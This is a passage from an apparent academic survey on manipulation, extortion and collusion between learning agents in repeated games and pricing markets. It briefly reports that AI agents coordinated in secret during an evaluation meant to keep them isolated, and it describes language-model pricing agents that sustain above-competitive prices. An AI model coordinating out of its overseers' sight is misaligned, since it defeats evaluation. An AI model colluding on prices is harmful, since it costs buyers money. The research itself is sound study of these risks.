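In chicken, a player that always defects leaves the other a payoff of 0 for defecting or 1 for cooperating. A learner that recognises this does best to cooperate, which gives the stubborn player 4. In the 2005 experiment, AIξ gave way to such an opponent.

Economists call the most that a player could get by committing to a move in advance its Stackelberg payoff. In his MIT lecture slides, Manea, in *Reputation*, writes it as

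u₁* = max over a₁ of the min over σ₂ in BR₂(a₁) of u₁(a₁, σ₂)

Here BR₂(a₁) is the set of player 2's best responses to the move a₁. Player 1 chooses the move that gives it the highest payoff after player 2 has responded, assuming that player 2 picks whichever best response is worst for player 1. The resulting payoff is 4 in chicken, and also 4 in the battle of the sexes for the player who prefers the theatre. In the prisoner's dilemma it is only 1, because player 2's best response to a commitment to cooperate is to defect.

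A player in a game with simultaneous moves can't commit by moving first, but a reputation can have the same effect. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents who each play only once. The opponents assign a positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player being a committed type that always makes its Stackelberg move. A long-lived player who isn't committed can imitate this type, so its payoff in any Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as its discount factor approaches 1.

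*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) illustrates this with a firm and its customers. The firm chooses how much effort to make, and each customer buys either a customised or a standard product. Each cell shows the firm's payoff first and the customer's second.

| Firm's effort | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

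Low effort always earns the firm 1 more in the current round. If customers know the firm is ordinary, a patient firm could get any payoff from 1 to 2 in equilibrium. The firm would like a reputation for high effort, but nothing in the repeated game makes customers more likely to expect high effort after seeing it many times.

Suppose customers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the firm always makes a high effort. A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks the probability of high effort is at most ½. Each time a customer buys the standard product and the firm makes a high effort, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the firm always does so. That probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most nine times. By always making a high effort, the firm therefore gets at least 2δ⁹, where δ is the discount factor, or about 1.83 when δ is 0.99. No equilibrium can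 give it less, since it can always follow this plan. When δ is 0.9, the plan guarantees only 0.77, which is less than the firm would get by making no effort.

*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) describes this limit on the number of surprises as the crucial step of the 1989 proof, and stresses that the long-lived player must expect to play for many rounds. The limit is closely related to the one on bad forecasts in section 2, and it applies to universal learners too. Suppose a universal learner's prior gives a weight of 2⁻²⁰ to the hypothesis that the other player always defects in chicken. If the learner cares only about the current round, it defects only when it gives the other player's defection a probability of at most 2/3. Each time the other player defects in such a round, the weight of that hypothesis grows by a factor of at least 1.5, so the learner can defect against a player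 who always defects in at most 34 rounds.

### When both players are patient

A patient learner may hold out longer because it may expect resistance to bring higher payoffs later. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, study two equally patient players, only one of whom might be a committed type. They prove that a reputation for commitment still helps that player if the commitment gives it the highest payoff it could get without pushing the other below its floor (the payoff the other can guarantee itself), and leaves the other exactly at that floor. Chicken meets this condition because the committed player gets 4 and the other gets its floor of 1. The battle of the sexes doesn't, because a player who gives way gets 2, above its floor of 4/3.

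A reputation is easier to establish when it hurts the other player, and Cripps and colleagues compare two games to explain why. In the first, both players get 1 if they coordinate on one particular pair of moves and 0 otherwise. Even in this game, the second player may hold back from coordinating for a very long time if it believes that the first is probably an ordinary player who would punish it for coordinating too soon. If the players are patient, even a small chance of such punishment is enough to deter the second player.

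In the other game, an incumbent gets 2 and a rival gets 0 if the rival stays out of the market. If the rival enters, the incumbent gets 0 and the rival gets −1 if the incumbent fights, or each gets 1 if the incumbent accepts the rival. When the incumbent gets close to 2, the rival gets close to 0, so little is left to reward the rival for resisting. Therefore, if the incumbent always fights, the rival keeps entering for only a limited number of rounds.

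The theorem doesn't apply to two universal learners, because each is uncertain about the other. It also requires types other than the ordinary and committed ones to be unlikely, but a universal prior contains very many of them. One such type might reward a partner for resisting until the discount weight has fallen to a half, which takes 69 rounds at a discount factor of 0.99. If the partner thinks this type is likely enough, it will resist for that long, and a learner trying to establish a reputation will lose much of its payoff in the meantime.

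If each player might be stubborn and each wants the other to give way, Cripps and colleagues conjecture that the players fight a war of attrition until one reveals itself as ordinary. Chicken shows how costly that can be. Suppose both players defect, and in each round each gives in for good with probability h. If we ignore the small chance that both give in at once, giving in now is worth 1, and holding out for one more round is worth 4h + (1 − h)δ. The two are equal when

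h = (1 − δ)/(4 − δ)

At a discount factor of 0.99, h is about 0.33 per cent, so it takes about 150 rounds on average before one player gives in. Taking turns would give each player 2.5, but because both hold out for 4, each expects only about 1, and they lose everything they could have gained by agreeing.

This is an equilibrium model, and nobody has proved that universal learners behave this way. AIXI cannot commit to holding out, because it recalculates its best move every round.

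### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player may gain from a policy that reacts to the other player, but not from always making the same move. Such policies can be very effective against an opponent who cares about later rounds, though Mailath and Samuelson note that they are of no extra help against short-lived opponents. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that guarantee their user a fixed multiple of the other player's gains from cooperation.

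With the payoffs of section 1, the following strategy extorts twice the other player's gain:

| Extorter's last move | Other's last move | Extorter's reward | Other's reward | Probability that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the other player always cooperates. The extorter switches from cooperation to defection with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.5, so it cooperates in 5/7 of rounds in the long run. The other player averages 3 × 5/7 = 15/7, or about 2.14, while the extorter averages 3 × 5/7 + 4 × 2/7 = 23/7, or about 3.29. Compared with mutual defection, the other player gains 8/7 and the extorter gains 16/7, twice as much.

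The ratio is the same for any opponent. Let x be the extorter's reward in a round and y the other's, and let c be 1 if the extorter cooperated and 0 if it defected. In all four rows of the table,

P(extorter cooperates next) − c = 0.1 × [(x − 1) − 2(y − 1)]

The left side is the expected change in the extorter's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game this change must average zero, because cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The right side must therefore also average zero, so the extorter's average reward exceeds 1 by twice as much as the other player's does. By the same reasoning, tit for tat gives both players equal average rewards.

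A patient opponent does best to give in. Whatever the extorter did in the last round, one more cooperative move by the other player raises the probability that the extorter cooperates next by 0.5. That is worth 1.5 to the other player in the next round, and 30 per cent of the effect carries over to each later round. The move costs 1, so it pays if

1.5δ / (1 − 0.3δ) > 1

This requires a discount factor above 5/9. Below that, the victim should defect.

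A patient victim may still do better by refusing if the extorter can learn. Suppose the victim defects for K rounds, after which the extorter switches permanently to mutual cooperation. Refusing is then worth about 1 + 2δᴷ, which exceeds 15/7 if δᴷ is above 4/7. The victim can refuse for up to five rounds at a discount factor of 0.9, or up to 55 at 0.99, and still come out ahead. The extorter also loses twice as much as the victim in each round of refusal. An extorter that expected refusal would have no reason to start, just as a bargainer gains nothing by asking for more than the other considers fair if the other reliably punishes such demands. But if the extorter is a fixed program, a patient victim only loses by refusing.

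AIξ's hypotheses include this extortion strategy, so AIξ should be able to learn it and then give in. AIXI's prior includes it too, but AIXI could also consider that the extorter may back down. If both players use the strategy, each would have to gain twice as much as the other. This is possible only if neither gains anything, so both end up with 1.

Extorting a player that always cooperates is also not an equilibrium, because the extorter would earn 4 instead of 3.29 by always defecting. When two learners' play converges to equilibrium, an uneven split can last only if the victim accepts its smaller share but is ready to punish any further demand.

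### Manipulating no-regret learners

Most theorems about manipulating learners concern no-regret learners, which are simpler than universal agents. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single move in every round, against the same sequence of moves by the other player. A no-regret learner ensures that its average regret per round goes to zero. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how much an opponent, which they call the optimizer, can earn if it knows it is facing such a learner.

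They prove that the optimizer can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg payoff per round, where the commitment may now be to a random mix of moves. The result assumes that the learner has no move that some alternative always matches or beats. The optimizer repeats its Stackelberg mix, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best response. Every other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose such replies in only a vanishing share of rounds. In chicken, the optimizer can get close to 4 per round.

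The optimizer can't get more than this on average if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, as in matching pennies, or if the learner has only two moves. The same limit applies if the learner has no swap regret, meaning that it could not have gained significantly by replacing every use of one move with another.

In other cases, the optimizer can sometimes get more. Many common learning methods are "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose a move whose total reward so far is well below that of another. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the optimizer exploits this. The table shows their game, with the optimizer's payoff listed first and a small payoff set to 0.1 for simplicity.

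| Optimizer's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg payoff is 0. The learner will play Right only if the optimizer plays Bottom at most half the time, because otherwise the learner prefers Middle. Under that limit, the optimizer's gains at best cancel out its losses.

Now suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, Left would have earned the learner 50, Right 0 and Middle −500. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round and falls behind Right after 50 rounds. Middle gains 1 per round but doesn't catch up with Right until the end of the game. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each. The optimizer averages 0.9 per round over the whole game, and this average approaches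 1 as the learner's small payoff from Left against Top shrinks.

The learner earns a total of about 0, as much as any single move would have earned, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 450 more if it had played Middle every time it played Right, so it has a large swap regret. This trick would not work against a learner that avoids swap regret.

AIXI probably wouldn't be exploited this way either, because it considers the order of events. After a long run of Bottom, it would expect Bottom again and play Middle, and the optimizer would lose 2 per round. The example therefore shows the danger of learning only from totals. AIXI's weakness is that it gives way to commitments it predicts correctly.

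In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 more per round than cooperating against any fixed sequence of moves by the other player. A no-regret learner therefore ends up defecting in almost every round, even against tit for tat. As a result, other players can't extort cooperation from it or sustain mutual cooperation with it.

An optimizer playing against two no-regret learners may get less than its Stackelberg payoff, as *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) later showed with a counterexample. The optimizer can guarantee itself only the payoff from a variant of the Stackelberg game in which the learners' replies may be correlated.

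Finding the best way to manipulate a learner can also be computationally hard, even for an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of moves whose payoff is within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible. This holds for a broad class of mean-based learners, even if the optimizer randomises.

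The proof takes a hard problem about networks, finding a large set of points with no two connected, and turns it into a game. The optimizer has to "activate" a point before it can collect rewards from it, and some of the learner's moves limit the reward if two connected points are active. A nearly optimal sequence of moves would therefore reveal a large set of unconnected points.

When one player's gain is the other's loss, the optimizer's problem is easy. It can choose a best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round. Its total payoff falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret, so against a no-regret learner the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

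The hardness result concerns the worst case, so many games may still be easy to solve. It also gives no protection against AIXI, whose computing power is unlimited by definition. For real agents, even the Stackelberg strategy can take a lot of computation to find, and *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies how an optimizer could use outside advice to approximate it.

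### Opponent shaping

Researchers in machine learning have built agents that deliberately influence how others learn, a technique they call opponent shaping. An early method was LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters of two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent would stay the same. LOLA instead tries to increase

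V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

The term Δθ₂ is the other agent's expected next learning step, and η is the size of that step. Since the step depends on θ₁, the first agent can choose its policy partly to influence what the other agent learns.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a reward-maximiser cooperates only if its partner reacts strongly enough to its moves (section 4). The partner gains 3 from each additional cooperative move the reward-maximiser makes, so it has a reason to react more strongly. LOLA takes this incentive into account, while an ordinary learner overlooks it.

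Weis and colleagues divide later methods into two groups. Some, like LOLA, calculate how an agent's behavior will affect the other agent's next update, which requires an assumption about how the other agent learns. Others treat a long series of games, during which the other agent updates many times, as a single game and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find out what works. These methods need no such assumption, but they require one agent to learn slowly while the other learns fast. Research in 2025 extended both approaches to language models.

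Meulemans and colleagues object that methods like LOLA often implicitly assume that the other agent isn't also shaping. If both agents use such a method, each has a wrong model of the other. Adding the second agent's shaping to the first agent's model doesn't solve the problem, because the second agent can make the same correction, and so on without end.

A universal learner with a grain of truth avoids this regress because its prior includes the other agent as it really is. It also needs no separate method for shaping. If some of AIXI's hypotheses describe a learner, its planning includes influencing what that learner learns. An AIXI whose prior leaves out the other learner might still discover how to influence it, but this is not guaranteed.

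### Does mutual pressure lead to cooperation?

If each agent tries to shape the other, the result may be better for both than if only one does. A 2025 paper on learning-aware agents proposed a mechanism for this. Agents first learn to extort ordinary learners, which keeps them from settling into mutual defection. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating. Weis and colleagues tested this mechanism in the experiment described in section 4.

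The agents adapt to each other within a game, while training changes their neural networks only between games. Adapting quickly makes an agent vulnerable, because the other agent can gradually learn through training to exploit that adaptation.

Weis and colleagues stopped training one agent, and a new agent then learned to exploit it. With the standard learning method, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation, and the frozen agent earned at most 0.5. With the predictive method, the new agent earned only about 0.9, which was more than the frozen agent earned but less than full mutual cooperation would have given it. Weis and colleagues suggest that the predictive agent may be harder to exploit, or that the standard method may be better at finding weaknesses.

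They then trained two of these exploiters against each other. With the predictive method, which was more stable, both agents became more cooperative during each game, and training between games reinforced the change. Agents in the mixed population also tried to extort each other at the start of a game, before cooperation increased. When they recognised a fixed opponent that didn't reward cooperation, they mostly defected.

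Two players with the same fixed extortion strategy both end up with 1, the payoff of mutual defection. The agents in the experiment can avoid this because they change their strategies in response to pressure, both during a game and between games, so each can teach the other that cooperation earns a higher payoff.

The experiment supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't establish that mutual extortion produces cooperation in the mixed population. Removing the fixed players from training led to mutual defection, but it also removed the agents' experience with partners who reward cooperation, which might matter for other reasons. The game was small, with two moves and one set of payoffs.

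The two agents in each pair had the same design and kind of training, so neither had a lasting advantage. Equal pressure may be why they reached an even outcome. Weis and colleagues did not test whether a more patient or faster learner would also settle for equal shares. The nearest comparison is the frozen agent, which could no longer learn between games and got the smaller share.

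## Collusion against a third party

Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of a third party who wanted them to compete or act separately. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, for example, accomplices who both keep quiet cooperate at the expense of the police. The agents' own payoffs don't distinguish collusion from cooperation that everyone would welcome, because those payoffs don't include the harm to the third party.

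The third party may be a group of customers, an examiner or the agents' owner. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many OpenAI agents had communicated and coordinated with one another during an evaluation in which they were meant to be isolated. Most research on collusion between learning agents, however, concerns sellers who set prices.

### A market with two sellers

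Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, use a pricing game that many later studies have adopted. Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make, and both choose their prices at the same moment. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of potential buyers who choose the first seller is

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

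The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The first seller's profit per potential buyer is (p₁ − 1) · q₁. The table shows the results for 1,000 potential buyers.

| Prices | Sales | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 471 each | 223 each |
| Both charge 1.925 | 365 each | 337 each |
| One charges 1.66, the other 1.925 | 622 and 217 | 412 and 201 |

At the competitive price of 1.473, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. The sellers' joint profit is highest when both charge 1.925. At that price, the number of people who buy nothing rises from 57 to 270, and the rest pay more. By economists' usual measure for this kind of demand, the buyers lose about 390 in total, while the sellers together gain about 230.

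A seller who expects the other to charge 1.925 does best to charge about 1.66, which raises its profit from 337 to 412. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to undercut would ruin the arrangement if the sellers met only once. Now suppose that they meet repeatedly and respond to any undercutting by charging the competitive price forever. Undercutting is then worth

(1 − δ) × 412 + δ × 223

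Undercutting is worth less than 337 per round if the discount factor δ is above 75/189 (about 0.4). At δ = 0.95 it is worth about 232, so a patient seller keeps its price high.

Milder punishments can also sustain collusion. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) describes a pricing algorithm that learned to punish a deviation for a single round and then return to cooperating. If the punishment in this game is one round at the competitive price, undercutting gains 75 now and loses 114 in the next round, so it is unprofitable when the discount factor is above about 0.65.

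### Agreement, punishment and stalled learning

Sellers can reach high prices in at least three ways, and buyers may pay the same amount in each case. The sellers can explicitly agree on a price, as in an ordinary cartel. They can collude tacitly, never discussing prices but each keeping its own high because it expects the other to punish a cut. Or their learning can stall before they discover that they could gain by undercutting.

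One can tell tacit collusion from stalled learning by asking whether a seller would gain by changing its policy, given how the other would actually respond. If it would, learning has stalled. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Other economists apply it to any high prices that learning algorithms produce without human design, and some call high prices that result from stalled learning "spurious" collusion.

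*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes one way learning can produce high prices without punishment. The paper calls it spontaneous coupling because the two learners' estimates become statistically linked. The prisoner's dilemma of section 1 shows how such a link can form. Suppose two learners don't remember past moves and keep only an estimate of what each move earns. After each round, each learner shifts its estimate for the move it just made a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Both initially value defection at 2.5 and cooperation at 2.

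Both therefore defect and earn 1. After four such rounds, their estimates for defection have fallen to 1.98, so both switch to cooperation in the same round. They now earn 3, which raises their estimates for cooperation and keeps them cooperating. Neither learner is rewarding or punishing the other. When occasional exploration reveals that defecting against a cooperator earns 4, cooperation can break down. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes the resulting pattern as alternating phases of cooperation and defection.

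*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three conditions that earlier work identified for such spurious collusion. The learners explore little, update only the estimate for the action they took, and often take the same action in the same round. In the example, a learner that also calculated what cooperating would have earned against a defector would have lowered its estimate for cooperating towards 0 and kept defecting. John Asker and colleagues found in 2024 that short-sighted pricing algorithms settle on competitive prices when they update in this way.

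### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether simple algorithms could learn tacit collusion with no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each possible price in each situation. Each seller could choose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. In the version they studied most closely, a seller updated one entry after each round by the rule

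new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

The sellers usually picked the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes explored by picking one at random. The probability of exploring fell from 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds to about 2 per cent after a million. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

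They measured the results by profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive price and 100 per cent at the maximum joint profit. The average gain was 85 per cent, which corresponds to a profit of about 320 for each seller in the table above. It stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning and exploration settings.

To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for a single round. The other seller then cut its own price, and both prices gradually returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller cut its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. The forced cut was unprofitable for the first seller in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced that seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average.

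If the forced cut was small, both sellers then cut their prices further. Calvano and colleagues argue that these further cuts make sense as punishment but would be odd in a system that was just returning to its resting point. Their reading is also supported by two other results. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 16 per cent, and the gain was also small when the sellers couldn't remember past prices. Much of the remaining gain came from the coarse price list, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available one gives a gain of about 12 per cent.

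Calvano and colleagues found that in about half the sessions, each seller's policy was a best response to the other's along the path of play. The policies were very rarely best responses after every possible history.

### Did the sellers learn to punish?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, then tested the finished policies with learning switched off. They reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced price cut, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But they dispute that the sellers had learned to deter undercutting.

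One of their tests forced a seller to raise its price instead of cutting it. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other seller still responded by cutting its price, on average to about 1.51. This repeats an earlier finding by Epivent and Lambin. An effective policy may punish every departure from the usual price, including increases, so the result isn't decisive.

The return to high prices is also less informative than it seems. Each seller's next price depends only on the last pair of prices, so once both policies are fixed, each of the 225 possible price pairs leads to a single path. In 89 per cent of seller pairs, all these paths ended at the same prices or the same cycle of prices. Those sellers would therefore have returned there after any disturbance. Sellers whose tables were filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, though they took almost three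 times as long.

The strongest evidence is Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's calculation of each seller's best possible response to its partner's fixed policy, including plans that deviate for many rounds. Switching to that response would have raised discounted profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Both sellers were already playing best responses in only one of the 1,024 pairs. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy wasn't profitable, but there was a profitable plan that the sellers had never found.

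That is hard to reconcile with the equilibria that Calvano and colleagues reported in half their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test covered only single departures from the usual prices, although Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with best responses. Training may also matter, since most pairs in the new study trained for a fixed two million rounds. When five further pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original experiment, the average possible gain fell to 10.4 per cent, but five pairs are too few to settle the question.

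Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired the sellers with a program that started at a high price but would switch permanently to the competitive price after any undercutting. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the sellers had undercut it. Yet a table of the same size can hold a working punishment policy, since the researchers wrote two by hand.

The evidence therefore supports the existence of a limited form of punishment, which makes the simplest kind of undercutting unprofitable. It doesn't show that the high prices would survive against a seller that plans well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the pairs had reached something like the subjective equilibria of section 3.

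### New partners, more sellers and less time

A seller that had learned a general policy of punishment should be able to use it with a new partner. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs, an index of how far prices rise from the competitive level towards the joint-profit level fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar fall in profit gain, from 85 to about 20 per cent. Each original pair had apparently learned its own convention. When Calvano and colleagues let the new pairs keep learning, the pairs recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

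Economic theory predicts that collusion is harder with more sellers. Suppose n sellers offer identical products and share the joint profit equally. A seller that undercuts slightly takes the whole market for one round and earns nothing afterwards, so collusion lasts only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This minimum is 0.5 with two sellers, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. Random entry and exit reduced the gain to less than 60 per cent and made undercutting profitable in a sizable share of cases. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on algorithmic collusion still concerns markets with two sellers.

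Coordination is also harder when the agents have more prices to choose from. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, after two million rounds of training, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. In this game, an index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of about 37 per cent. Calvano and colleagues reported a gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices when sessions ran until behaviour settled, so some of the decline may be due to too little training.

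The most practical objection is that learning takes too long. Q-learning often needs about a million rounds, which would take more than a century if prices changed hourly. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, conclude that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm's objective. They also point out that the sellers in such experiments use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, although another pricing rule would earn more. They argue that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit agreement.

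Firms could train their algorithms in simulations first. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that when experiments judge sellers only by their final prices, exploration costs the sellers nothing, so training becomes a kind of game played before the real one. But the tests with new partners show that what an algorithm learns in a simulation may be of little use against an unfamiliar competitor.

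Faster algorithms weaken the objection about time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, in which neural networks estimate the value of any price, not just those on a list. What a seller learns about one price therefore also changes its estimates for nearby prices. High prices could emerge within 50,000 rounds, which is still almost six years of hourly changes. In 36 per cent of the deviations tested, the other seller's response made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from deviating was typically only hundredths of a per cent. But one-round tests can miss more profitable plans, as the Q-learning audit shows.

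The choice of algorithm can also determine whether prices rise. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) surveys families of learning rules that provably reach competitive prices and contrasts them with others that reach high prices by learning tit for tat or through statistical mistakes.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing behaviour. Most came at about the time the software spread.

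A station may adopt software because its market is changing anyway, which would distort a simple comparison. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it. In a 2020 version of the study, they estimated that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it and rose by 28 per cent if both did.

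These comparisons count against the harmless explanation that the software merely helped stations understand demand, since stations without competitors should then have benefited too. But the study has no data on the algorithms themselves, so it can't show whether they punished price cuts, got stuck at high prices or followed rules that someone had written for them. Frick notes that the margins rose gradually over about two years, which is far less time than Q-learning would need with hourly price changes and similar to the time human sellers have taken to coordinate.

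### Language models as sellers

Language models need no training in a particular market, so much of the objection about time doesn't apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents play essentially the same pricing game for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation. In each round, the agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The agents could influence each other only through their prices.

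Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should protect its profits, while the other suggested trying aggressive prices and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the instructions that stressed profit led to much higher prices and brought total profits close to the joint maximum. A company could therefore push prices up through wording that seems innocent. The main findings also held when demand was noisy or uneven, when the sellers used different algorithms, and with the newer model GPT-5.2.

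The agents' notes may explain why. Some contained warnings against starting a price war, and these were more common with the instructions that led to higher prices. To test whether the warnings mattered, Fish and colleagues went back to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and reran the game from there. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

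This shows that concern about price wars can raise prices, but not how much of the original effect it explains. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The pricing data are also consistent with punishment, since agents tended to cut their prices after a competitor did, and the response faded over several rounds. The audit of Q-learning computed best responses to its agents' full policies, but Fish and colleagues didn't do this for theirs.

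Sellers can also collude by dividing a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) gave language-model agents several products and let them choose how much of each to sell. The agents tended to specialise in different products, which reduces competition even without an agreement on price.

### High prices without threats

Prices can stay high even if one seller never responds to what the other does. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024) studies a market in which the first seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm, as defined in section 7. A second seller, the optimizer, then enters and draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution. The paper proves that both sellers can earn a constant fraction of what a monopolist would earn.

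A small example shows how this works. One buyer arrives each round, is willing to pay up to 1 and chooses the cheaper seller. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, so competition would push the price to almost 0. Suppose the optimizer draws its price X so that, for any price p from 0.37 up to 1,

P(X ≥ p) = 0.37 / p

In 37 per cent of rounds, the optimizer then charges exactly 1, and in the rest it charges less. If the learner charges p, it wins the sale with probability 0.37/p, so it earns about 0.37 on average at every price in this range. A slight adjustment to the optimizer's rule makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner then sells only when the optimizer charges 1, and earns about 0.37 per round. The optimizer sells in all other rounds and also earns about 0.37 per round on average. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, although neither seller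 threatens the other.

The learner is doing as well as it can against the optimizer's prices. If the learner also avoids swap regret, the optimizer can't do better either, because it can't get more than its Stackelberg payoff from such a learner. The two policies then form a Nash equilibrium. High prices can therefore arise without threats or a failure to optimise, contrary to the common view.

If the optimizer always charged slightly less than the learner, it would gain for a while but lose later, because the learner would discover that it now earns more by lowering its prices. The learner's response has the same effect as a punishment, but it is ordinary learning and would occur against any competitor.

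*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues against calling this collusion, because collusion requires choices by at least two parties and only the optimizer behaves non-competitively, while the learner competes as well as it can. It also argues that a seller should count as colluding only if it had a reasonable alternative that was not collusive. The objection does not affect the mathematics, but it matters for regulation because it is hard to see what the learner should have done differently.

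### Competition law

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so sellers who reach the same prices without one may be acting legally. Learning algorithms make this distinction harder to apply because they can produce high prices without anyone in the company intending it. In a 2026 speech, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

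Authorities may be able to examine an algorithm more directly than they can examine a human manager. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could require a company to hand over its software and then test it in a simulated market. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that detection is likely to be easier with the full code and training data than with a record of past prices. A price record doesn't show how a seller would have responded to a price cut that nobody made.

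Researchers disagree about what authorities should do. Den Boer and colleagues see no reason yet to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless companies use them to carry out an agreement or design them to collude. The survey of no-regret learning suggests that a regulator might instead require the kinds of algorithms that provably reach competitive prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest disrupting established pairs of algorithms, although sellers that keep learning can coordinate again.

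### Universal learners as sellers

If two universal learners were patient enough, permanent competitive pricing and permanent prices of 1.925 would both be equilibria of the pricing game, and the folk theorem allows many outcomes in between. The convergence theorems of section 3 therefore permit collusion but do not guarantee it. Copies of the same agent might also keep prices high without punishment, because each expects the other to choose as it does.

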